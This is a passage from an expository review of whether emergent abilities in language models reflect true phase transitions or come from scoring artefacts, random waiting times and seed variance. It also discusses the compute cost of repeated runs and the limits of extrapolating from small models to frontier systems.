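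An abrupt gain during training can produce an abrupt gain across model sizes. If larger models acquire an ability sooner and every run stops after the same number of steps, the smaller models stop before acquiring it and the larger ones stop after. A plot of performance against model size then shows a jump, even though no particular size is special.

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to abrupt gains in ability between smaller and larger models. They collected results from several families of large models, including GPT-3 and PaLM, and called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. On tasks such as arithmetic and translation, accuracy stayed low over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. Extending the curve from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise.

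### How scoring can produce a jump

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if every token of an answer is right. If each token is right with probability q, independently of the others, an answer of n tokens is right with probability qⁿ.

| Chance that a token is right | Chance that it is wrong | Exact match, 10 tokens | Exact match, 20 tokens |
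|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6% | 0.004% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 11% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 35% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% | 36% |
| 0.975 | 0.025 | 78% | 60% |

The error per token halves from each row to the next. If that error falls as a power of model size, each halving requires multiplying the size by the same factor, so the rows are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis. The error declines steadily, but the pass rate on a test with 10-token answers rises from almost zero in the first row to 60% three rows later.

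The 20-token column is close to the 10-token column shifted down one row, so longer answers delay the rise without making it steeper. This makes the rise a crossover if answer length counts as the system's size.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that most jumps disappeared when they switched to scores that change continuously, but some remained. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) cite Schaeffer and colleagues' figure that 8% remained among the tasks with the strongest breakthroughs in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests.

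A continuous score can also make an abrupt gain look smooth. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi et al., 2024) gives the example of adding 10 and 11. One smoother score measures how far each digit is from the correct one. The answers 22 and 11 then score the same, because each has one digit off by one, although 22 misses the correct answer, 21, by 1 and 11 misses it by 10. A model could improve steadily on such a score without getting better at addition. A smooth curve obtained by changing the score therefore doesn't prove that the ability grew smoothly.

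### A threshold in the loss

Model size alone doesn't determine how well a model has learned, since a small model trained on more text can outperform a larger one. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) therefore plotted test scores against pre-training loss, the average of −ln p over the training text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 tasks.

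Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whatever their size. On eight tasks, including reading comprehension and common-sense questions, scores improved from the start. The other four tasks were exam questions (MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese) and school mathematics problems in both languages. On these, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, at which a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 11%. The smaller models trained on up to 500 billion tokens stayed close to guessing on all four.

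This result connects the two kinds of abrupt gain, because further training and increasing size both lower the loss and can take a model across the threshold. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) takes this as evidence that emergence depends on the training process as well as scale.

Du and colleagues tested the scoring objection on the two sets of exam questions. The probability that a model gave to the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, started to improve earlier, but Du and colleagues point out that this need not mean better answers. With four options, a model that puts all its confidence in a random one has an average Brier score of 1.5. Giving each option 25% halves the score to 0.75 without making the model any better at picking the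 correct option.

Scores climb gradually once the loss falls below 2.2, so the threshold is a bend in the curve rather than a jump. A continuous transition would produce a bend, but many smooth curves that start out nearly flat also appear to bend. Loss is also an awkward control parameter because it is a result of training. Its value depends on the text and the tokenizer, so there is no reason to expect a threshold of 2.2 in a model trained on another corpus.

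The flat stretch may occur because a model must learn the format of multiple-choice questions before its knowledge can affect its score. Zhao and colleagues attribute the jumps in MMLU scores to learning the format. That can't be the whole explanation for Du and colleagues' models, which improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar format. Du and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the difficulty of the questions.

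### Percolation in an artificial language

A theory of emergence would be more convincing if it predicted how the transition point moves when something else changes. Lubana and colleagues attempted this with small transformers and an artificial language. The language has a grammar and restrictions on which words go together, so that a man can walk but a telephone can't. Its 900 entities and 18,000 properties fall into ten classes, and each entity can occur with 15% of its class's properties. The models saw new sentences at every step, so unlike networks in grokking, they had no fixed training set to memorize before generalizing.

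The models learned in stages. They produced grammatical sentences after about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps, they suddenly learned which verbs can join which subjects and objects, and soon afterwards they got better at putting scrambled sentences back in order. They chose correct descriptive properties just over 10% of the time, about what a model would get by guessing among ten classes. After roughly 10,000 steps this accuracy began to rise, eventually reaching 30% to 35%. Remembering pairs from the training sentences could account for at most 20%, so the models must have inferred some pairs they had never seen.

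Lubana and colleagues explain this last stage with percolation, the theory that Pesce and colleagues applied to pruned networks. Lubana's group links an entity to a property whenever the two have occurred together. If "man" and "lawyer" share some properties, a model can infer that lawyers may also have other properties of men. The model can make such inferences across most of a class only when the links within that class form a large connected cluster.

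The threshold follows from the same reasoning as in the branching process. Let E be the number of entities, K the number of properties, and p the chance that a given pair is linked. An entity has about pK links to properties, and each of these has about pE links to entities. A trip from entities to properties and back therefore multiplies the number reached by p²EK. The cluster keeps growing if this factor is above 1, so the threshold is at

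p = 1/√(EK)

The total number of links at that point is p times EK, which is √(EK), or about 4,000 for the artificial language. If the number of links grows in proportion to training time and the number of entities stays fixed, the transition should occur after a number of steps proportional to √K, so quadrupling the number of properties should double the number of steps.

The trained models matched this prediction. When Lubana and colleagues divided the number of steps by √K, the later rise in descriptive accuracy began at about the same point for different values of K. The earlier rise, which came from learning the grammar, did not depend on K, as one would expect.

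The theory seems to predict how the transition moves better than it predicts where the transition occurs. Even at one new pair per step, a model would have seen 4,000 pairs by step 4,000, well before the rise began. Perhaps a model has to see a pair several times before the pair counts as a link.

The transition for unscrambling sentences with descriptive properties scaled differently, as K^1.5, and the exponent rose to nearly 2 when Lubana and colleagues doubled the number of entities. They can't yet explain this but suspect an interaction with other things the model is learning. So percolation accounts for one of the two abilities that should depend on it.

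The theoretical transition is continuous, so this is a candidate for a critical point in the strict sense. The trained networks provide evidence only about where the transition occurs. In a percolating graph, the bend at the threshold also gets sharper as the graph grows, and K is a natural size variable for testing for this sharpening. Lubana and colleagues averaged over three seeds, which would be enough to locate a bend, but measuring fluctuations would take many more runs.

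### When success depends on the seed

Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of networks that differed only in their random seeds, and found that a jump in accuracy across sizes can come from a gradual change in the probability of success. Their main task was addition, with the digits reversed and marks added to help the network align them. They trained the networks on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used 200 seeds at each of 15 settings of width or depth, which gave them a distribution of accuracies for each setting.

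In the smallest networks, every run failed on the longer numbers. In networks of intermediate size, the accuracies formed two groups, one close to zero and one much higher. As the networks grew, more of the runs fell into the higher group. The most common accuracy jumped when that group became the larger one, while the average accuracy and the share of successful runs rose more gradually.

In a hypothetical example, the share of seeds that succeed rises from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% over five network sizes. A researcher who trains one network of each size and plots the results has a 57% chance of seeing a clean jump, with failures up to some size and successes from then on. In another 41% of cases, a larger network fails where a smaller one succeeded. Someone who sees the clean jump may well conclude that the ability requires a certain size, although a tenth of the smallest networks have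 it.

The runs still formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues measured the highest loss on any token in each answer, which changes continuously, so the groups are not an artefact of exact-match scoring. This is consistent with the calculation about 10-token answers. Scoring can turn smooth progress into a jump, but it can't divide networks of the same size into two groups if their underlying losses form only one.

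The pattern also appeared in English grammar and in larger models. In the grammar experiment, networks had to turn statements into questions, and the training examples fitted both the correct rule and a simpler wrong one. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70%. Six-layer networks usually scored 100%, but some consistently followed the wrong rule and scored 0%, so an average over seeds would describe neither outcome.

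For the larger models, Zhao and colleagues replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models with random weights, then trained the models further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU, some of the 80 versions of the 500-million-parameter model scored near zero and the rest scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The distribution of loss on the questions also had more than one peak (a statistical test rejected a single peak with p < 0.001), while the distribution of training loss had only one. The versions near zero had failed to answer in the required format, which limits what the experiment shows about knowledge. Resetting the last layers is also a substitute for training from scratch, which would have been too expensive to repeat so often.

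Even in this account, one change is abrupt. Successful runs of the addition task first appeared when the networks reached three layers or two attention heads, and they were already clearly separate from the failed runs. Zhao and colleagues take this as the minimum capacity for the task. However, layers and heads come in whole numbers, so researchers cannot test a network between two layers and three for a gradual change.

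The two groups could be a sign of a first-order transition. If so, the range of the control parameter over which both appear should shrink as the system grows. The addition experiments can't test this because their control parameter is model size itself. Experiments that vary the proportion of useful training data at several fixed model sizes could.

### Induction heads

The best-known abrupt change during training is the formation of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying from earlier text. Catherine Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that transformers develop them suddenly. If the text contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and raises the probability of B as the next token. A model can use this to complete a name it has seen only once, earlier in the same text. Olsson and colleagues linked the change to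 a sudden improvement in in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to make better predictions.

The mechanism takes two heads in successive layers. The first records at each position which token came before it. The second finds a position whose record matches the current token. Neither is much use here without the other, which may be one reason the ability appears suddenly. A model with a single layer can't form induction heads because the second head needs the output of the first.

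In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) measured the change with a score from Olsson and colleagues. They gave a model 50 random tokens twice in a row and calculated how strongly each token in the second copy attended to the token that followed it in the first. Because the sequence is random, the model can't have memorized it. The score rose after about 2 billion tokens in Pythia models and much earlier in small models that Aoyama and Wilcox trained themselves. The timing depended on the number of updates as well as the number of tokens, so changing the batch size shifted it.

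Researchers often call this change a phase transition. Aoyama and Wilcox define the transition as the first checkpoint (saved copy of the model) at which the score exceeds a chosen threshold. This definition is useful for dating the transition, but it doesn't show that the change was abrupt, because a smoothly rising score would also cross the threshold.

### Ten seeds of Pythia

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, combined the two approaches by following individual abilities through many training runs of the same model. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. Each run lasted 143,000 steps and had 154 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 steps apart.

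Baherwani and colleagues first tested repetition. They gave the model a string, followed by the same string without its last token, and the model had to supply that token. They counted the ability as present if the model assigned the correct token the highest probability, and looked for the first checkpoint where it did.

All ten seeds of the 160-million and 410-million-parameter models solved the task, but some of the smaller models never did. Among the models that succeeded, the ability appeared at widely different times, and on average earlier in larger models. The same trends appeared in three other tasks, which required the model to finish a word it had seen earlier in the text, continue a numbered list, and work out which of two people, John or Mary, had received something.

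Within each run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Since each test involved only one token, the sharpness of the rise can't come from multiplying many probabilities. But a plot of probability can still hide early progress. A rise from 0.01% to 0.1% to 1% looks flat, although each step is as large on a logarithmic scale as the step from 10% to 100%. Plotting the loss on the token would show whether the model was already improving before the sharp rise.

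### Moving attention into an earlier checkpoint

Baherwani and colleagues then investigated what had changed inside the model. They gave the same prompt to the first checkpoint with the ability and the one just before it, and recorded how each attention head in the later checkpoint distributed its attention over the prompt. They then reran the earlier checkpoint with one head's distribution replaced by the recorded one and all weights unchanged, and measured how much the probability of the right token increased.

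After doing this for every head, they selected the 16 with the largest effects and replaced all 16 distributions together. This recovered most of the ability that the earlier checkpoint lacked. In the repetition task, one of these heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token it should copy, which are the two parts of the induction mechanism. One checkpoint earlier, both heads had attended almost evenly to the whole prompt.

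This causal evidence is stronger than observing that attention and ability change at the same time. It shows that the earlier model could already use the right information once its attention pointed to it, but the rest of the model may have become able to do this only shortly beforehand. Patching the same distributions into much earlier checkpoints would show when. Baherwani and colleagues chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to measure the recovery, so the recovery would probably be somewhat weaker on a new prompt.

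A single prompt is a narrow test of an ability. Arrival times varied between prompts even within one task, so a score averaged over many prompts would rise more gradually than the probability for any one of them. Different copying prompts also depended on partly different heads. In the 410-million-parameter models, any two prompts shared about 23% of their important heads, compared with 5% by chance.

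The same averaging may explain why the overall loss falls smoothly. In a theory by Eric Michaud and colleagues, a model learns a very large number of separate skills, each abruptly, and the sum of many small drops in the loss at different times looks like a smooth curve. Averaging could also explain why Baherwani and colleagues found random arrivals while Du and colleagues, whose tests average over many questions, found orderly curves.

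### A task with a known answer

Nobody knows in advance which attention pattern a model needs for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues built a task for which the required pattern is known. The model receives 16 random bits and must output 16 more. Each output bit depends on three of the input bits and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The three input bits for each output stay the same throughout a training run, so the model has to learn which ones they are.

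A transformer with one layer and eight heads learned this in sudden steps. The loss stayed flat for long periods, and each drop came when the model learned one more output bit. In the drop that Baherwani and colleagues examined, two heads had switched from attending almost evenly to attending to the correct triple. The order in which the model learned the outputs differed from seed to seed.

The task gives little reward for partial progress, because a head that has found two of the three bits predicts whether their total is odd no better than one that has found none. There are 560 possible triples among 16 bits. When each output depends on 8 bits, there are 12,870 possible sets, and the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When Baherwani and colleagues added a bias that pushed attention toward the correct bits, the model learned the same task in fewer than 1,000 steps, without long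 plateaus, so finding the attention pattern was evidently the hard part.

Here the loss itself drops abruptly, so the jump isn't an effect of how the task is scored, but it does depend on the architecture. Models with more heads learned faster, and Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for the pattern independently. MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with learned weights that mix positions the same way for every input, learned the task about ten times faster than a transformer.

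A second task came closer to a finite-size test. The model had to predict a row of cells, each of which depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. As the rows grew from 4 cells to 256, the loss curves changed from smooth to abrupt, and at 512 cells the model learned nothing in 10,000 steps. This change resembles the sharpening that a phase transition requires, but Baherwani and colleagues kept the number of tokens per batch fixed, so longer rows also meant fewer examples per step. The initial plateau also lengthened with the rows, which makes the drop after it look more sudden even if it takes just as long. Measuring the width of the drop relative to the time at which it occurs would separate the two effects.

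### A transition read from vocabulary

In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) argue that abrupt changes don't require a large model. If so, researchers can study them with less compute, and the paper calls small models "practical laboratories". Hong and Hong trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters on Tiny Shakespeare, a text of about 1.1 million characters. The model worked one character at a time, so it had to learn to spell. At each checkpoint, they generated 30,000 characters and sorted the resulting words into correct ones, which occur in the training text, and incorrect ones.

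Several measures changed together between epochs 230 and 250 in all five seeds, while the loss fell smoothly. The average length of the correct words rose from about 1.5 letters to 2.5. The number of different incorrect words peaked and then collapsed. Fragments such as "y" and "yo" gave way to "you".

Hong and Hong's main order parameter is the index of dispersion. They split the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and divided the variance of the counts by the mean. The index is 1 for a Poisson distribution and lower for more regular counts. The index for correct words started near 1 and ended below 1, while the index for incorrect words did the opposite. They interpret this reversal as a reorganization of how the model forms words.

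The reversal has a simpler explanation. Suppose each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others. The number of correct words in a window then has mean 21q and variance 21q(1 − q), so its index of dispersion is 1 − q. The index for incorrect words is q. If q rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the first index falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.9, with no change in how the words are arranged. Hong and Hong's other statistic, the distance between the counts and a Poisson distribution, would also change with q. The measures are therefore much less independent than Hong and Hong suggest, and the agreement between the measures is weaker evidence than it seems.

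Hong and Hong describe their measures as continuous and present this as an answer to Schaeffer and colleagues, but they count a word as correct only if every letter is right, which is exact-match scoring applied to words. Under this scoring, a gradual improvement in predicting letters would produce a faster rise in the share of correct long words.

They also see signs of a first-order transition, because the model made more varied errors just before it improved, which they compare to a system crossing a barrier between two stable states. But a model that has just started to write longer words can misspell them in many more ways, since there are 26 possible one-letter strings and 17,576 three-letter strings. The variety of errors would rise and then fall as spelling improved, even without a barrier.

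Hong and Hong used only one model size, so even with better measures they couldn't attempt a data collapse or check whether the change gets sharper in larger systems, whether Binder cumulants for different sizes cross, or whether the peak in the fluctuations keeps growing. Five seeds are also too few to tell whether a histogram has one peak or two. Hong and Hong list finite-size scaling and the order of the transition as future work. So far they have observed a fairly rapid improvement in spelling, which small models are well suited to study.

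### Waiting for an ability to arrive

The abrupt gains in language models are a mixture, and random waiting times probably explain more of them than phase transitions do. Suppose that a model has the same small chance of finding the right attention pattern at every step. If the average wait is τ steps and training lasts T steps, the share of seeds that succeed is

1 − e^(−T/τ)

Over Pythia's 143,000 steps, the share of successful runs is 39% if the average wait is 286,000 steps, 63% if it is 143,000, 86% if it is 71,500 and 98% if it is 35,750. The jump within each run is sudden, but the share of successful runs rises smoothly as the average wait shortens. If larger models have shorter waits, this produces both the random arrival times that Baherwani and colleagues observed and the changing odds that Zhao and colleagues observed. A researcher who trained only one seed per size would see an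 emergent ability, and exact-match scoring would make the jump look even steeper.

A random waiting time doesn't rule out a first-order transition, because supercooled water also freezes at a random moment. A network might similarly stay in a poor solution after a better one has become favoured, as the student with binary weights does. But none of these studies of language models has shown two competing states with a boundary that sharpens as the system grows. There is even less evidence for a critical point in the strict sense. The most promising case is percolation in Lubana and colleagues' artificial language.

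Arrival times could help decide between the explanations. If a model learns a pattern by chance, with the same odds at every step, the ratio of the standard deviation of the arrival times to their average is 1. Adding heads that can each learn the pattern independently lowers the average but leaves the ratio at 1. If progress instead builds up from many small contributions until it crosses a threshold, the ratio should fall as the model grows. Ten seeds per size give only a rough estimate of the ratio, but a hundred would give it to within about 10%. Models of 14 or 31 million parameters are small enough to train that many times.

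## What a small network lets an experimenter do

The main advantage of a small network is that it takes little enough compute for an experimenter to train it many times. Growing fluctuations distinguish a critical point from an ordinary steep curve. Measuring them takes many runs that differ only in their seed, because a single run gives one value of the order parameter, which isn't enough to estimate its spread.

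### How many seeds are enough

If the values from n seeds follow a bell curve, the standard error of their estimated variance, as a fraction of the true variance, is

√(2/(n − 1))

| Seeds | Error of the variance |
|---|---|
| 3 | 100% |
| 5 | 71% |
| 10 | 47% |
| 50 | 20% |
| 200 | 10% |

These errors are large compared with the effects that finite-size tests look for. Doubling the number of spins in a Curie-Weiss magnet raises its susceptibility peak by 41%. With 10 seeds at each size, the ratio of the two measured peaks has an error of about 67%, which hides the increase. With 50 seeds the error is about 29%, which still gives only weak evidence of the increase. An experimenter who can't run 200 or 300 seeds per size has to use sizes that are further apart, or fit a trend through many sizes.

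The formula also underestimates the error near a transition, where outcomes often don't follow a bell curve. If one run in ten succeeds and the others fail, the error with 50 seeds is 38%, not the 20% the formula gives. The Binder cumulant is also noisy because it uses fourth powers. For a bell curve centred on zero, its error with 50 seeds is about 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 2/3.

Estimating an average takes far fewer runs than measuring fluctuations. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) describes 3-billion-parameter models trained on artificial data before ordinary text. Most configurations were run only once because compute was limited, but one was run with three seeds. The gains on two standard tests were large for all three seeds, while the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so even its sign depended on the seed. Three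 seeds can confirm a large difference between averages, but they are almost useless for measuring fluctuations.

Five training runs give only a rough estimate of how much the loss varies between runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports this spread for a 300-million-parameter model, using five runs for each kind of randomness. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the order of the data changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources acted independently, their variances would add, and the standard deviation with both changing would be 0.0105. The measured 0.0082 suggests that either source alone produces most of the variation. But each standard deviation has an error of about 35%, so the two sources could still be independent.

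What the experimenter randomizes also matters for a susceptibility. Bi and colleagues used the same split of the sums into training and test data for all 50 seeds at a setting. An unusual split would shift all 50 runs together, and adding seeds would not reveal it.

For language models, the best public resource is the set of repeated Pythia runs that Baherwani and colleagues analysed. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) produced it for *PolyPythias* by adding nine seeds to the original run at each of five sizes. Two of the ten runs at the largest size had loss spikes during training and ended with unusual accuracy. Such outliers can be mistaken for a sign of a critical point. If two runs in ten lie three standard deviations below the mean of the other eight, measured by the spread of those eight, the variance across all ten is about 2.4 times what it would be without outliers. When this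 happens only at the largest size, it looks like a variance peak that grows with the system.

Image networks take little enough compute to train that experimenters can use much larger ensembles. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) compared 10,000 random seeds for a small image network. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) draws on hundreds of thousands of trained networks and concludes that much of the scatter in test accuracy comes from the limited number of test images, and that the networks would hardly differ on the full distribution of images. An experimenter therefore has to subtract the test set's contribution to the scatter in a score before treating the rest as fluctuation of the network.

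### What the runs cost

A rule in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a research group that tracks the growth of AI, gives the number of operations needed to train a transformer:

6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data

For a language model, each token counts as an example. Bi and colleagues' transformer has about 0.4 million weights. Each training step uses 512 two-token sums, so 40,000 steps process about 41 million tokens. One run takes about 10¹⁴ operations, and the coarse sweep of 6,500 runs takes about 6 × 10¹⁷.

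Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, over thirty million times as many as the whole sweep. The estimate relies on second-hand reports about hardware and training time, but even if it were thirty times too high, the ratio would still be about a million.

Tiny networks use large chips inefficiently, so they reduce running time by less than they reduce the number of operations. Bi and colleagues needed two to four hours on A100 chips for each group of 50 runs. At that rate, running the 130 groups in the coarse sweep one after another would take 11 to 22 days, which is still practical for a university lab.

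Repeating a training run becomes expensive well below the size of GPT-4. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and says one run at the largest size costs roughly $100,000. At that price, 50 seeds at a single setting would cost $5 million, and a grid of 130 settings with 50 seeds each would cost $650 million. Allen-Zhu instead trained each model at two or three learning rates with a fixed seed. This shows whether a conclusion holds at more than one learning rate, but not how much results vary between seeds.

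Large companies could now repeat some of the older training runs. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that one Microsoft site could complete 23 GPT-4-scale runs each month, so repeating a run with 50 different seeds would take a little over two months. But by Epoch AI's estimates, xAI's later model Grok-3 used about 22 times as much compute as GPT-4, so the same site could complete only about one run of that size a month.

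### Tasks with a known answer

When a model learns from ordinary text, nobody knows exactly how many examples of a given skill it has seen or how hard they were. Allen-Zhu (2025), an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, avoids this problem by training small models from scratch on five artificial tasks, each meant to isolate one skill. In one task, the model reads a shuffled list of links, each pointing from one item to another, and must name the item k links after a given one without writing down the intermediate steps. The experimenter chooses the length of the list and the largest k. Allen-Zhu compares such tasks to the frictionless planes of physics, which remove complications to reveal a basic law.

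These tasks can reveal differences between designs that score about the same when trained on ordinary text. Allen-Zhu reports that when models with 1.3 billion parameters are trained on 100 billion tokens of text, changing the random seed can change accuracy by 2 to 4 points, as much as many of the differences between designs. Models also barely learn some skills. In one test, the model reads the birth years of three people and, for each of three others, which of the first three was born in the same year. It then has to give the birth year of someone in the second group. In Allen-Zhu's larger experiments, even transformers with 8 billion parameters were right only about half the time, compared with a third for guessing. The other models did about as well as guessing, so their scores can't show which design would learn the skill best.

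Small models trained on the right data gave clearer results. On a version of the linked-list task, a transformer with fewer than 100 million parameters and extra connections between neighbouring tokens quickly became almost perfect. Three designs that replace attention with a mechanism that needs less computation struggled with one or two links. Each run costs 100 to 1,000 times less than a large one.

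However, the small experiment measures how readily a design learns from many clean examples, while the large one measures whether ordinary text teaches the skill. Allen-Zhu both devised the method and tested it, so replication by another group would strengthen the evidence.

Allen-Zhu mixes in examples of intermediate difficulty so that models acquire skills early and consistently, without the long delays of grokking. A researcher looking for a phase transition would instead want to vary the share of these examples, because it may determine whether learning is abrupt.

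Baherwani and colleagues varied the structure of their data by choosing how many input bits affect each output in a task with a known attention pattern. Transformers could learn the task when very few or nearly all of the bits mattered, and had the most trouble in between. The number of possible sets of bits is also largest in between. With 16 inputs, it peaks at sets of eight, and there are as many sets of thirteen as of three. With 32 inputs, there are about 600 million sets of sixteen, and the models didn't learn patterns of intermediate size. The number of candidate patterns may therefore be a useful control parameter, though nobody could count them in ordinary text.

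### Watching and intervening

Frequent measurements are easy in a small network. Bi and colleagues recorded their order parameter every 25 steps, up to 1,600 times per run. A change that takes 500 steps would span about 20 of these measurements, but it could fall entirely between two Pythia checkpoints, most of which are 1,000 steps apart. Larger models usually have even fewer checkpoints. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten Llama-2 models with 7 billion parameters for which other researchers analysed 21 checkpoints but did not release them.

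An experimenter can also change a small network and see what happens, as Baherwani and colleagues did by moving attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint. In the smallest networks, an experimenter can try every combination of changes. A computer can test all 1,024 combinations of ten units being on or silenced, but 128 units have about 3 × 10³⁸. The Transmitter's *Not playing around*, an essay on toy models in neuroscience, describes a network with a single hidden neuron in which a common method, silencing one neuron or connection at a time, gave a misleading account of how the network worked. The researchers therefore developed a way to silence elements in combination, and later applied it to a model with 56 billion parameters.

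Errors in a theory are also easiest to find in small networks. Rubin and colleagues, for example, could compare the noise threshold they had calculated with the behaviour of trained networks, and a mismatch would have counted against the theory. No comparable calculation exists for a frontier system.

### When the network is too small

A small system blurs a transition and can also hide its order. Bi and colleagues saw hints of a first-order transition only at p = 307 and p = 397, and would have missed them if they had stopped at 251, the largest prime on their coarse grid.

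Some small networks have no transition. Very narrow tanh networks, for example, have no chaotic phase. Zhao and colleagues found that one-layer networks added numbers perfectly at the lengths in their training data but never learned to add longer ones, however wide the networks were. Someone who only widened one-layer networks might conclude that transformers can't acquire this ability.

Small models can also have problems that larger ones don't. van der Wal and colleagues report that accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in every Pythia size except the largest of the five. They connect this drop to earlier work on saturation, in which a model's internal representation has too few dimensions for its large vocabulary. An abrupt change late in a small model's training might come from this bottleneck.

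### Choosing what to enlarge

Finite-size scaling requires a larger version of the same system, and a neural network study can provide one in several ways. Bi and colleagues kept the network fixed and enlarged the task. As p increased from 53 to 397, the number of possible sums grew 56-fold and the number of weights per sum fell from about 145 to about 3. Chen and colleagues also varied p, with the number of hidden units fixed at 500. Wang instead kept an XOR task fixed and used eight network sizes, so the number of weights per example rose with network size.

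In solved models such as the binary perceptron, the number of examples per weight is the control parameter. These experiments may therefore have lowered a control parameter as they enlarged the network, so disagreement between them would not be surprising even if each measured its own system correctly. Enlarging the network and the data together, as Rubin and colleagues did, avoids this problem but requires a theory of how fast each should grow.

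A network's "width" can mean the number of attention heads or the size of each head. Baherwani and colleagues found that adding heads kept improving learning, while making each head larger helped little beyond a minimum size. Two experimenters who both doubled the width could therefore get different results.

It is also hard to vary only the size of the model in large experiments. Allen-Zhu used one tokenizer for the models with 1.3 and 3 billion parameters and another for those with 8 billion, and left two stabilizing techniques out of the largest transformers. These differences don't affect comparisons between designs of the same size, but they make the three sizes unsuitable for finite-size scaling.

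### Choosing what to measure

Magnetization is an obvious order parameter for a magnet, but a network has no equally obvious choice. Once the runs are finished, computing twenty candidate order parameters takes little more work than computing one. If an experimenter tries ten independent measures, each with a 5% chance of passing a test by accident, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The experimenter can also choose the range of sizes and the part of training to average over, and trying several options for these adds more chances of an accidental pass.

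Bi and colleagues were fairly open about these choices. Using the three strongest directions of activity in their order parameter, instead of five, led to the same conclusion, but using ten weakened the separation. They also screened other measures, which they describe as validation and not as a search for the best crossings. To estimate the transition point, however, they found every place where the Binder curves for two sizes crossed, then kept only the main group of crossings. The narrow spread they report describes only that group, so it is weaker evidence of a shared crossing than an equally narrow spread across all the crossings would be.

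The remedy is to choose the order parameter, the range of sizes and the rule for selecting crossings using one set of runs, then apply them unchanged to new seeds and larger sizes. Bi and colleagues partly do this with their dense grid, which applies the same measure to larger primes. Small networks take little enough compute that an experimenter can do it in full.

### The argument over toy models in neuroscience

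Neuroscientists also debate how simple a model should be. The Transmitter's essay defends networks with as few as two or three neurons because a researcher can understand them completely. A model that is harder to understand than the animal it represents is of limited use as an explanation. Many laboratory tasks reduce behaviour to a choice between two buttons or levers, and networks with one to four neurons can solve many of these. The essay contrasts them with Centaur, a language model with more than 70 billion parameters used to predict human behaviour in such tasks. By a rough count of connections, Centaur is about 1,000 times larger than the brain of a fruit fly, which can also make decisions and learn from rewards.

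The essay concedes that some phenomena appear only at scale. In deep visual networks, for instance, successive layers seem to represent edges, then shapes, then objects, a progression that a three-neuron network can't reproduce. Natural behaviour may also be too complicated for toy models. Even then, the essay argues, a model should be as simple as the problem allows.

Criticality is one of the phenomena that need many units. Three neurons can illustrate a feedback loop or a threshold, but would show hardly any trace of a transition that sharpens as a network grows. The essay also argues that if a method fails in a toy model, it is hard to see why the problem would disappear at scale. This argument is limited too, because Binder crossings are unreliable in a magnet of three spins but work well in one of ten thousand. A network for studying criticality therefore has to be larger than the smallest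 one that can do the task, but still quick enough to train hundreds of times at several sizes.

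## From small models to frontier systems

Physicists successfully use simulated magnets with far fewer spins to work out how a piece of iron behaves. Applying a result from a small language model to a frontier system is usually much less reliable, because the simulated magnets meet several conditions that language models rarely do.

### What justifies an extrapolation

The simulated magnets form a single family in which only the number of spins changes. Theory also says how each measurement should depend on that number. In a magnet of N spins, for example, the susceptibility peaks at a temperature that approaches the critical temperature as

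T_peak = Tc + k/N^s

In the Curie-Weiss magnet, s is 1/2. When Tc, k and s are all unknown, the formula can fit almost any three measurements, so testing it requires a measurement at a fourth size.

To extrapolate to a frontier system, a researcher would likewise have to specify how width, depth, learning rate and data grow together, name a quantity that should follow a formula, and measure it at several sizes. The prediction should also come before the large run, because someone who already knows the result can usually find a formula or a scoring method that would have predicted it. It should include an error bar, because a prediction that an ability will appear "somewhere above 10 billion parameters" is almost impossible to refute.

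### What universality leaves out

Universality would make extrapolation easier, because a small transformer trained on artificial text could have the same critical exponents as a large one trained on internet text. But this universality applies to continuous transitions, and hardly any claimed transition in a trained network has passed the tests for continuity.

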